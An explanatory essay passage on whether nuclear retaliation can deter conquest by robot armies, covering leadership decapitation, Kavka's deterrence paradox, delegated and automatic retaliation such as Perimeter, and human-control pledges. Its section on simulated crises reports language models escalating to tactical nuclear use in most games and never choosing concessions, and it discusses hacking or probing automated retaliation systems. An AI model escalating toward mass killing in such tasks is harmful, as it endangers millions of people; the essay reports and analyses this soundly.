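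American planners built this system for speed because a nuclear attack could destroy missiles in their silos within half an hour. During a robot invasion, the president would have days or weeks to decide. But a nuclear response would also be the first use of nuclear weapons in the war, and governments may make first use harder. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that some experts think more people would have to approve first use in Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that reformers in the United States mostly want to prevent an unwise first strike. If Congress had to approve first use, the president would also need its approval to use nuclear weapons in response to conquest by conventional forces.

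Retaliation requires someone with command authority who is alive, knows what has happened, still controls the government and its forces, and is willing to give the order. Suppose the attacker thinks each of these four conditions has an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. Then w is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. With the other numbers from the large invasion, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.0625 × 100, or about 5.06, still just above the gain of 5. An attacker planning a large invasion would therefore need to be very confident that it could interfere with the decision.

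### Killing the leadership

Small autonomous drones could make it easier to kill a president, a cabinet and the leaders of parliament at the same time. Governments have prepared for attacks on their leaders since the Cold War. Since 1980, for example, the United States has kept one senior official away from events that bring the rest of the leadership together.

China may be the most vulnerable to the sudden death of its leader, who holds three posts, each with a different deputy. Lewis and Tertrais expect such a death to cause a succession crisis. North Korea took a week to appoint a new supreme commander after Kim Jong Il died in 2011. A week without a leader could be disastrous during a missile attack. During a ground invasion, it would mostly delay retaliation, as long as some missiles survived and the launch crews accepted the new leader's orders. They might doubt the authority of an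 obscure, unelected minister.

Killing the leadership also makes the attack look much more serious. A successor whose colleagues have just died may be more willing to retaliate than they were, and nobody may be left with the authority to surrender. Killing the leadership is therefore a poor way to protect a small seizure, such as a valley, since the original leader would probably not have used nuclear weapons over it.

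### False information and advice that nobody can check

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with only five, and he knew that the system was new. He correctly treated the warning as a false alarm. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

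An invader would want a leader to make the opposite mistake and ignore a real attack. That is hard to arrange once robots are in a town, because residents can report them by phone. It would be easier to forge information that few people can check. A false report that the defender's submarines have been destroyed would make retaliation seem impossible, and one that the invader plans to stop at the next river would make it seem unnecessary.

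A leader sees very little of the original evidence from satellites, radars and other sensors. AI could help people interpret this data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. But an attacker who knew what the software filtered out might be able to disguise a real missile. Agahi also doubts that a system that is good at detecting launches could assess the political situation well enough to determine what a launch means.

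Advice is harder to check than a warning because it often depends on what a rival will do next. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders under pressure may consider only the responses an algorithm suggests. They may also trust the machine over their own judgement (automation bias). Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects automation bias to be worst while a technology is new and people overrate it. They may later trust it too little.

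Experience would not easily correct these errors, because there have been so few nuclear crises to learn from. A system's record of correctly labelling a million satellite images would be very weak evidence that it could predict whether a particular rival would stop after taking one province. A country far behind in AI might also rely on foreign models, possibly from the invader. It could protect itself by keeping analysts who work from the original evidence and report directly to the leader, though they might struggle to persuade the leader that a system that had usually been right was now wrong.

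This is mostly a future danger for the United States. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence and office work than for nuclear operations.

### Persuasion, bribery and coups

If one person decides whether to retaliate, an attacker has to sway only that person. It could offer a president money and safe exile, or threaten the president's children. It could also use AI to forge calls from allies or write arguments tailored to the president.

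A committee may be much harder or much easier to influence than a single leader, depending on how it votes. Suppose each of nine members has a 10 percent chance of giving in, independently of the others. If a majority can order retaliation, the attacker needs five members to give in, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. If the vote must be unanimous, the attacker needs only one, and the chance rises to 61 percent. In practice, the members might all fear the same thing and give in together. Pakistan's leaders endorsed unanimity in 2003, but a former head of its nuclear planning staff has said that a majority would be enough if they could not agree.

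An attacker could also support a seizure of power inside the defending country. A coup does not by itself remove the nuclear threat, because a general who takes over a country usually wants to keep control of the whole country. After Pervez Musharraf seized power in Pakistan in 1999, his government created the body that now controls the country's nuclear weapons. The attacker would need new rulers who depend on the attacker or at least share its goals.

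Even a failed coup could help an invader for a few days. During the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, plotters confined Mikhail Gorbachev to a villa in Crimea and took away his nuclear briefcase. Officers in such a crisis may not know whose orders are lawful. Robots would make a coup easier because the plotters would need fewer soldiers and police to cooperate. If the new rulers then invited foreign robots in to keep order, they would not regard the robots' arrival as an attack, and nobody with command authority would want to retaliate.

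### Why retaliate after deterrence has failed?

A leader who is alive, well informed and in control may still see no reason to retaliate. The threat was meant to prevent the attack. Once the attack has succeeded, a nuclear strike would kill many people in the attacking country, most of whom had no part in the decision to attack, and would probably provoke a nuclear strike on the defender's own people.

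The philosopher Gregory Kavka explored this problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose that conquest would do the defender 80 units of harm and that a nuclear exchange would add another 100. If the defender has no intention of retaliating, the chance of invasion is 50 percent, so the expected harm is 40. If it sincerely intends to retaliate, the chance falls to 1 percent and the expected harm is 0.01 × 180, or 1.8, so forming the intention is clearly better. But if the invasion happens anyway, retaliating adds 100 units of harm and saves nobody.

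Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do, contrary to the common view that intending a wrong act is also wrong. But a rational and decent leader who knows that retaliation would be pointless may be unable to intend it sincerely. Kavka illustrated this problem in 1983 with a story about a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness. The money arrives in the morning, and the person may keep it without drinking. Anyone who sees in advance that there will be no reason to drink by the afternoon will find it hard to form the intention at midnight.

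In Kavka's view, a good leader in this position might have reason to become a worse person, one who really would retaliate. A government could also give the decision to subordinates or machines in advance.

The philosopher David Gauthier replied that people should judge a plan as a whole. If adopting the plan offered the best prospects, he argued, carrying it out is rational even if the threat fails. This would make the threat consistent, but a leader would have to kill millions of people because of odds that no longer apply. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez accepted the common view that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. They concluded that because killing innocent people in retaliation would be wrong, intending to do so is also wrong, and governments should give up nuclear deterrence.

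A leader could not avoid the problem just by bluffing. The many officers who would launch the missiles have to be ready to obey, so they would still need to intend to retaliate even if the leader did not. The leader would also have to keep the bluff secret for years.

The philosopher David Lewis gave probably the best reply for practical purposes. He argued that the weapons themselves deter, because no sensible attacker would risk its cities on a theory about what the other side's leaders intend. This fits the deterrence condition, in which w is the attacker's estimate. Even a leader with no firm intention to retaliate can create the small doubt that would deter a large invasion. Leaders may not know what they would do, and people also retaliate out of anger or duty when it achieves nothing.

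AI could weaken this reply if it became very good at predicting individual people. An attacker that had studied a leader's speeches, private messages and past decisions might become confident that the leader would never retaliate. Such a prediction would be hard to test, since nobody has ever faced that choice. But if attackers trusted it anyway, doubt would no longer protect the defender, which would then need leaders who really were willing to retaliate.

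Kavka's problem is also less severe in a slow conquest than after an all-out nuclear attack. If the invader has taken two provinces out of ten, retaliation might still save the other eight. A single nuclear strike on the advancing robots could make the invader stop, although it could also start the nuclear exchange that both sides fear. The problem is most severe once the whole country has fallen, because retaliation can no longer save any of it.

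### Promises to keep humans in control

Several governments have promised that people will control nuclear decisions. In 2022 the United States said it would keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that this was probably the first such policy among the five officially recognised nuclear states. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and the three countries submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

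Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but saying nothing about the information used to make it. Vaddi wouldn't call this an agreement, although getting China to say anything on the subject was an achievement. Chris McGuire, another former US official, told ChinaTalk that people often misreport the policy as a ban on AI in nuclear command systems. McGuire thinks AI will be very useful for early warning and that only the launch decision has to stay with the president.

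The US Congress has taken a similar position. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed banning federal spending on any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass the bill. The defence authorisation act for 2025 instead states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Neither the bill nor the act would prevent an AI system from writing the briefing the president relies on.

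The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 with resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command networks. It demands human control and oversight of the whole network and urges nuclear states to publish policies guaranteeing this. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but is not legally binding. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school.

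The United States voted against the resolution in committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. France also voted against it. Both countries had already promised to keep humans in control, so their votes probably reflect a dislike of outside rules more than a plan to let machines launch missiles.

Talks in 2026 achieved little. In June, UN members met in Geneva for the first UN-sponsored discussion of military AI in general (Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026)). In November, about 100 countries backed rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the conference agreed only to keep talking for up to two more years (Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026)). On 4 December,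 the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting (the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026)).

A state that keeps its promise to have a human in the loop may still have little human control in practice. Kimball points out that governments have not agreed on what "human in the loop" means or how to enforce it. The phrase covers both a president who approves an AI system's recommendation after thirty seconds and one who spends a week questioning analysts.

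### Whether human control makes the threat more credible

Human control may weaken the threat of retaliation because people hesitate. Petrov had good reasons to doubt the warning in 1983, but an attacker might hope that an equally careful leader would doubt a real attack, or would refuse to kill millions of people. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that deterrence relies on the American military retaliating as soon as the president gives a legal order. Every additional person who has to agree may make prompt retaliation less certain.

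Human judgement can also make the threat more credible. Most nuclear-armed governments have deliberately left their nuclear thresholds vague, and a person can decide that an unforeseen attack, such as a bloodless expulsion by robots, has crossed one. A leader can order a single warning strike, as French policy allows, and then stop if the invader withdraws.

There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. Lewis and Tertrais found little sign that rivals take a nuclear threat less seriously when the leader has to consult others. They favour more deliberation in all nuclear-armed states, since very few of them could lose their whole arsenal to a surprise attack. More deliberation also makes sense in a robot invasion, where a government would usually have time to discuss its response.

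A leader's hesitation to use nuclear weapons probably matters little in a large invasion and more when an attacker seizes a small area, such as a valley. Refusing to start a nuclear war over the valley may encourage another seizure, but it could also save far more people than have ever lived there.

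## Delegated and automatic retaliation

Officers once asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a launch button during an exercise. According to History News Network, a Soviet general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. An attacker who heard that story might lower its estimate of w, the chance that someone with authority orders retaliation.

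A government can try to raise w by arranging retaliation that doesn't depend on the leader's nerve. In delegated retaliation, subordinates may order a strike under authority the leader gave them in advance. In automatic retaliation, a machine starts the strike when set conditions are met, and no human decides at the time.

### From sealed letters to a doomsday machine

Britain delegates the least. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine. A captain opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter reportedly tells the captain to retaliate, to hold fire, to use his or her own judgement, or to join an ally's forces. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so an attacker can't learn from old ones. The letters therefore keep some deterrent effect even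 if the prime minister has ordered the captains to hold fire.

American presidents have given commanders more freedom. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them no time or means to reach the president. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that presidents up to Ronald Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Blair (1993) describes the usual conditions as lost contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The early instructions were broader, and declassified records show that until 1968 they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even a conventional one.

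The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once leaders had switched it on, sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the system could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. According to a post on the blog site Daily Kos (2009), three or four officers worked through a checklist of these conditions before launching command rockets. The rockets would fly over bases and submarines and broadcast the order to attack, according to The Independent. American intelligence observed a probable test on 13 November 1984, when the Soviets launched a command rocket and an SS-18 missile 40 minutes apart.

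Perimeter therefore automated the detection of an attack, the transfer of authority and the sending of the order, but left the decision to officers. Early reports described it as more automatic. In The Independent's account, based on Blair's interviews with the system's developers, the sensors activated the rockets directly. According to the Daily Kos account, Soviet planners drew up a version without officers but abandoned it as too risky.

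North Korea may go further. Its 2022 law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan prepared in advance, if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law doesn't specify whether machines or officers would carry this out. Officers seem more likely, but an attacker planning to kill Kim Jong Un with small drones could not be sure.

The extreme case of automatic retaliation is the hypothetical "doomsday machine" that the American strategist Herman Kahn described in 1960. A computer would detonate enough nuclear bombs to kill everyone on Earth if its sensors detected a forbidden act. Kahn thought the machine would meet most of the requirements of a good deterrent, since it would be frightening, certain to respond and fairly cheap. He rejected it because nobody could control it, and a single failure would kill everyone. Goldstein and Salib describe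 a smaller version, in which a weak state threatens to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own land, which might cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences could not stop this because the state would not need to launch any missiles.

| Arrangement | Who or what decides at the time | Would it respond to a conquest without nuclear explosions? |
|---|---|---|
| British letters | A submarine captain, following the prime minister's letter | Perhaps, if the captain concludes that the government no longer exists |
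| American advance authority | A senior commander who cannot reach the president | Yes, under the rules before 1968 |
| Perimeter | Officers in a bunker, after sensors detect nuclear explosions | No |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Unclear | Yes, if the attack endangers nuclear command |
| Kahn's doomsday machine | A computer | Only if its designers make conquest a trigger |

Governments designed delegated and automatic retaliation mainly for a sudden attack that kills or isolates the leadership. An invader that used no nuclear weapons and left the leadership alone would probably not trigger either, however much land it took.

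### Tying one's own hands

Schelling explained why giving up control can help. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A government that could not call off its retaliation would have a similar advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a computer does not take into account how harmful or irrational a nuclear strike would be unless someone programs it to. Automatic retaliation would also avoid Kavka's paradox, since nobody would have to intend a strike that they would refuse to carry out when the time came.

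Delegating retaliation to a machine could greatly increase the attacker's expected loss in the deterrence condition. The attacker in the borderland example put the chance of a nuclear response at 2 percent, so its expected loss was 1.62, compared with a gain of 5. If it believed there was a 90 percent chance that a machine would respond, its expected loss would be 72.9 and it would not attack.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American system in 2019. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave a president too little time to respond before an attack cripples the command network, so the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They repeated the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks in March 2024. They were concerned with nuclear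 attacks on the United States, not conventional conquest, and very few scholars have supported their proposal.

Weaker countries have more reason to delegate or automate nuclear retaliation, especially if they doubt their second-strike capability. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a country whose rival gains a large conventional advantage from autonomous systems may rely more on nuclear weapons. A regime that fears its own generals might also automate its forces so that a few trusted people can control them. A small nuclear power facing autonomous forces could have all three motives.

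Two of Perimeter's developers said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, according to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might launch on a doubtful warning. If retaliation was certain to follow a real attack, the leader could wait to see whether any warheads landed. This is probably the best argument for delegating retaliation, and it doesn't require the enemy to know about the system. But it applies to a nuclear first strike, in which minutes matter, not to a slow conquest by robots.

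### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective by asking British citizens and Members of Parliament to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In the first version, the warning is vague. In the second, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses them. The third version adds that an AI system will launch the weapon automatically when Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both nuclear versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the third they also confirm that the system is on.

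The table compares the automated nuclear threat with the one that left the decision to people.

| Sample | Was the automated threat more believable? | Did it make people less willing to defy Putin? | Did people fear an accident more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20 percent strongly opposed defying him, against 10.9 percent | Yes, by over 13 points |
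| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Yes | Slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference: both groups of answers averaged about 39 percent | Yes, support for defying him was about 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The first study explicitly told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second omitted that sentence, which may explain its weaker result.

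Automation made the MPs more cautious even though it did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. MPs may also have thought that blaming an unprecedented machine would make it easier to justify to voters why they backed down. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

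The results support the theory only modestly. The nine-percentage-point difference is about ten of the 117 MPs, and few MPs are experts on nuclear weapons. Stating the threat plainly also mattered more than automating it. On a seven-point scale of opposition to defying Putin, the MPs' average rose by 0.39 when a vague warning became an explicit nuclear threat that people controlled. Automation added only another 0.18. A government could therefore get most of the benefit by making an explicit threat and leaving the decision to people.

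Automated retaliation could also protect the invader. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as defensive but argues that a similar system could shield an attack on Estonia or Poland. A country with a robot army could likewise seize a province overnight and announce that its computers would launch a nuclear strike in response to any counterattack. The victim, which had hoped to deter the invader, would then have to decide whether to test that threat by counterattacking.

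If both countries had such systems, neither could back down in a confrontation, so they could end up at war even though each adopted its system to prevent one.

### The risk of a false launch

An automatic system may launch when nobody has attacked. Suppose the chance of this is 0.5 percent a year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one false launch is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 0.22

or about 22 percent. If four countries each had an independent system this reliable, the chance would be about 63 percent.

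Whether a country should accept that risk depends on how likely conquest is without the machine. Suppose conquest would do the country 80 units of harm, and a nuclear exchange started by mistake would do it 100. A 0.5% yearly chance of a false launch then amounts to an average of 0.5 units of harm a year, so the machine has to reduce the yearly chance of conquest by more than 0.625 percentage points to be worth having. Few nuclear powers face a yearly risk of conquest that high. For the others, the machine would do more harm than good even if it made conquest impossible.

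Nobody knows the chance of a false launch, but warning systems have failed several times. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning screens show missiles that did not exist. Officers checked the data directly from the sensors and found no attack. An article in War on the Rocks points out that when Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet false alarm in 1983, he had noticed that the ground radars had not picked up any missiles. A programmer could tell a machine to check the radars too, but would find it harder to anticipate every strange detail that might make an officer suspicious, such as an attack with only five missiles.

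The stakes of such mistakes were high because, when the Soviet arsenal was at its peak, thousands of warheads were on alert and ready for use at short notice (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

A machine that works correctly can still produce wrong results if its data is bad. Soviet intelligence used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983. AI trained on far more data might do better, but it could not learn from a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, because there has never been one.

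Defenders of automation can reply that a government could switch the system on only during crises. If it did so for one month in every decade, the system would run for five months in 50 years. At the same rate of failure, the chance of a false launch would fall to about 0.2 percent. But explosions, jamming and cyberattacks are most likely to confuse the system during crises. If it were ten times as likely to fail in those months, the chance would be about 2 percent.

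A system can also require several signs of attack at once, as Perimeter did. Suppose that during a crisis there is a one in 1,000 chance that sensors wrongly report a nuclear explosion and a one in 100 chance that communications with the capital fail. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is one in 100,000. In a war they might well be related, because an invader's conventional missiles could shake the ground near the sensors and cut the cables to the capital in the same hour. In one of the three main scenarios in a RAND study of accidental nuclear war, Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, falsely indicates an attack.

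### Hacking, secrecy and bluffing

A conqueror with much better AI would have an interest in hacking an automatic retaliation system, because it could disable the system before invading. It would not have to persuade or kill anyone, and the defender might not notice that the system was disabled until it failed to respond. A third country could instead trigger the system to make two rivals destroy each other.

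Disconnecting the machine from outside networks helps, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that the Stuxnet cyberattack damaged an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet. They also cite wargames in which many players who knew of a weakness in a rival's nuclear command network exploited it. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of the groups with such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. Modern AI adds other weaknesses. Horowitz and colleagues explain that carefully altered data can make a neural network, the kind of software behind most current AI, misidentify its input with high confidence.

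Goldstein and Salib mention a design that would be harder to disable. The system would launch unless leaders regularly sent it a coded message not to. An attacker could not prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting the cables, because losing the message would trigger the launch. But a broken transmitter, or anyone able to block the message, could then start a nuclear war.

An automatic threat has to be public to deter anyone. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. According to KPBS (2009), Blair described it in 1993, but few people had heard of it before two books and a magazine article appeared in 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a scientist complains that the Soviets built such a machine and told nobody. The secrecy did nothing to frighten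 American leaders, but it makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders.

Another difficulty with publicizing an automatic system is that any government can claim to have one. As with border robots programmed to strike back, a rival can't easily check the software or be sure that the defender would leave it on. Inspectors who examined the software would learn how to attack it. In the experiments, intelligence agencies removed these doubts by confirming that the system was on.

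A doubtful machine can still deter. Suppose the attacker in the borderland example thinks there is a one in ten chance that the defender's system is real and would respond with 90 percent probability. Otherwise, it expects the usual 2 percent chance of a human response. Then

w = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108

and its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.108 × 100, or about 8.7, which is more than the gain of 5. The trouble is that one in ten may be too generous. Few governments would risk their capital on a machine that guards some empty borderland, so few attackers would believe that one had.

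### What would set the machine off

Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion because it produces a combination of flash, shock wave and radiation that almost nothing else produces. The slow seizure of a province has no such signature. Suppose 40 robots cross a border at night. They might be invading, smuggling goods or lost, or they might be the defender's own robots under an enemy's control. Cameras could count them, but nobody could tell from the count who sent them or whether the sender meant to keep the territory.

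The designers could set a simple rule, such as launching if foreign forces hold more than 1,000 square kilometres for seven days. An attacker that knew the rule could take 990 without triggering a launch. If the rule were secret, it would deter the attacker from crossing the line only through the same vague fear that a human leader already creates. A lower limit would protect more land but make a nuclear war over a mistake more likely. Leaving the limit vague would not help, because a person would have to interpret it later, which an automatic system is meant to prevent.

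Automation helps least where the nuclear threat is least credible. It could make retaliation for a nuclear first strike more certain, but that threat is already fairly credible. A threat to retaliate for a small seizure of territory is not very credible, but a machine would have trouble recognising the seizure, and the defender's leaders would still be alive to switch the machine off.

An invader defending its gains could automate retaliation more easily than its victim could, because the trigger would be easier for a machine to recognise. The trigger in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario was a missile launch or the arrival of strike aircraft, which radars and satellites can detect within minutes. Once its robot army had finished taking land, the invader could set its system to respond to the sudden, visible counterattack that the victim would need to get the land back. The victim's system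 would have to respond to a gradual loss. The invader's threat might still be hard to believe, since it would be risking its cities for land it had only just taken.

Delegating to people avoids some of these problems. A government could authorise the commander of a threatened province to fire a single nuclear weapon if an invader crossed a certain river and the commander had lost contact with the capital. The commander could tell an invasion from a navigation error. Delegation might deter an advance deep into the country, especially if the attacker planned to kill the leadership first. But a commander who panicked or disobeyed could start a nuclear war. And while the commander could still reach the capital, the decision would remain with the same hesitant leader.

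### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A system would need something like judgement to recognise a slow seizure, and the obvious candidates are large language models, the software behind chatbots. Payne (2026) says in *AI Arms and Influence* that nobody proposes letting them make nuclear decisions. But they already help with military analysis, and researchers have tested how they respond to simulated nuclear crises.

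In early studies, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne ran longer games in which three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises over issues such as territory, alliances and the survival of a government. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

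At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be anything from an alert to a strike, the other reduced its own level of force only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and a model chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents turned that choice into full nuclear war.

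GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause. The result still matters for automatic retaliation, because engineers might find a system restrained in calm tests and then rely on it in a crisis with an ultimatum.

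*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios as multiple-choice questions, with several variations. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

These results probably differ from Payne's largely because of the set-up. Payne had models play to win a long contest in which each side reacted to the other, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time. Neither study gives a rate of nuclear use that would apply in a real war.

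The answers in the larger study were also unstable. The researchers asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for just 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and the study had no human answers to compare with.

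Language can also affect whether a model launches a strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a board game where they could destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. Five of them did so in most runs, regardless of language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and did not need to strike, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 percent.

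Touchent's game provides little evidence about deterrence, because a strike always guaranteed victory and never brought retaliation. Touchent presented the scenario as a game partly because some models refuse to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. All three studies also tested model versions that developers have since replaced with more capable ones.

There is reason to doubt that a language model could serve as a binding commitment to retaliate. If the order of the options can change whether the model launches, its owner has made retaliation random rather than certain. Some randomness can deter, as Schelling argued, but the owner would not know how likely retaliation was or what might change that likelihood.

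A more consistent model would be easier to predict. An attacker that stole a copy could test it on millions of simulated invasions, which is impossible with a president, and look for the largest area of land it could reliably seize without triggering retaliation.

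## What retaliation could destroy that the attacker values

Even certain retaliation deters only an attacker that values what the missiles would destroy. The earlier examples mostly set the attacker's loss, L, at 100 and its gain at 5. If the other numbers from the large invasion stay the same, deterrence holds as long as L is above about 7. The threat would therefore fail only if the attacker cared about its losses roughly one-fifteenth as much as the examples assume, or less.

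No government that has faced a nuclear threat seems to have cared so little, but an attacker whose soldiers and workers are machines might.

| Attacker | What it values | Can nuclear weapons threaten it? | Would it believe the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government that answers to its population | Its citizens, its cities, the economy and staying in office | Yes | Probably, if it planned a large invasion |
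| A ruler whose economy and army no longer need the population | The ruler's own life and power, and the machines that support them | Partly | Perhaps, though the ruler may expect the defender to shrink from killing civilians |
| An AI acting for no state | Unknown, but it needs chips, power and machines to achieve anything | Partly, and only by striking some country's territory | Doubtful, since the defender might harm itself more than the AI |

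Governments that value what they already have are the easiest to deter. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, in a reply to a comment, that such an attacker would need to be strong enough to win with almost no losses. A democratic United States would not try to overpower China with new weapons unless it was nearly certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. Attackers that care mainly about the distant future, or can rebuild easily, would be willing to strike with a much smaller lead.

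### Rulers who no longer need their people

The dictator Shulman described, whose soldiers and workers are robots, could lose millions of citizens and still have an army and an economy. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that this creates a perverse incentive, because once machines do the work and leaders are personally safe, it becomes easier to trade civilians' safety for strategic gain.

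A ruler who is indifferent to civilians still has things to lose. Suppose the ruler counts civilian deaths as zero, but values the capital, the factories and personal safety at 20. The expected loss from a large invasion is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 20, or 14.6, which is still almost three times the gain.

Mao Zedong's China suggests that rulers who say they can accept enormous losses may still try to avoid them. In Moscow in 1957, Mao told other communist leaders that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border, Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear strike. China agreed to talks, and its leaders left Beijing that October because they feared an attack. Mao's government had shown little regard for its citizens' lives, but it evidently wanted to avoid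 a nuclear war. However, it still needed those citizens to farm and fight, so the case doesn't show how a ruler with robots would behave.

Indifference to losses would probably help a ruler more in a crisis than in an open invasion. An attacker with 5 to gain can accept up to a 25 percent chance of nuclear war if it has only 20 to lose, compared with 5 percent if it has 100 to lose. Automation could therefore give a ruler the advantage in the "balance of nerves" that Winter-Levy described on 80,000 Hours. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* likewise mainly predicts that leaders would grab resources and bargain more recklessly, without setting out to win a nuclear war, and might stumble into a war over something like a share of the Moon's surface.

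Threatening cities makes little sense against a ruler who does not value the people in them. The United States faced a version of this problem with the Soviet Union. A directive that President Jimmy Carter signed in 1980 put more emphasis on threatening what Soviet leaders were thought to value, including their armed forces and their own control of the country. But threatening rulers themselves gives them no reason to stop if they expect to die whatever they do, and they cannot order the robots to withdraw once they are dead.

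### What an automated economy would lose

An economy run by machines would also have a lot of expensive equipment to lose. The largest AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that 86 sites held about 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, an average of about half a percent each. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

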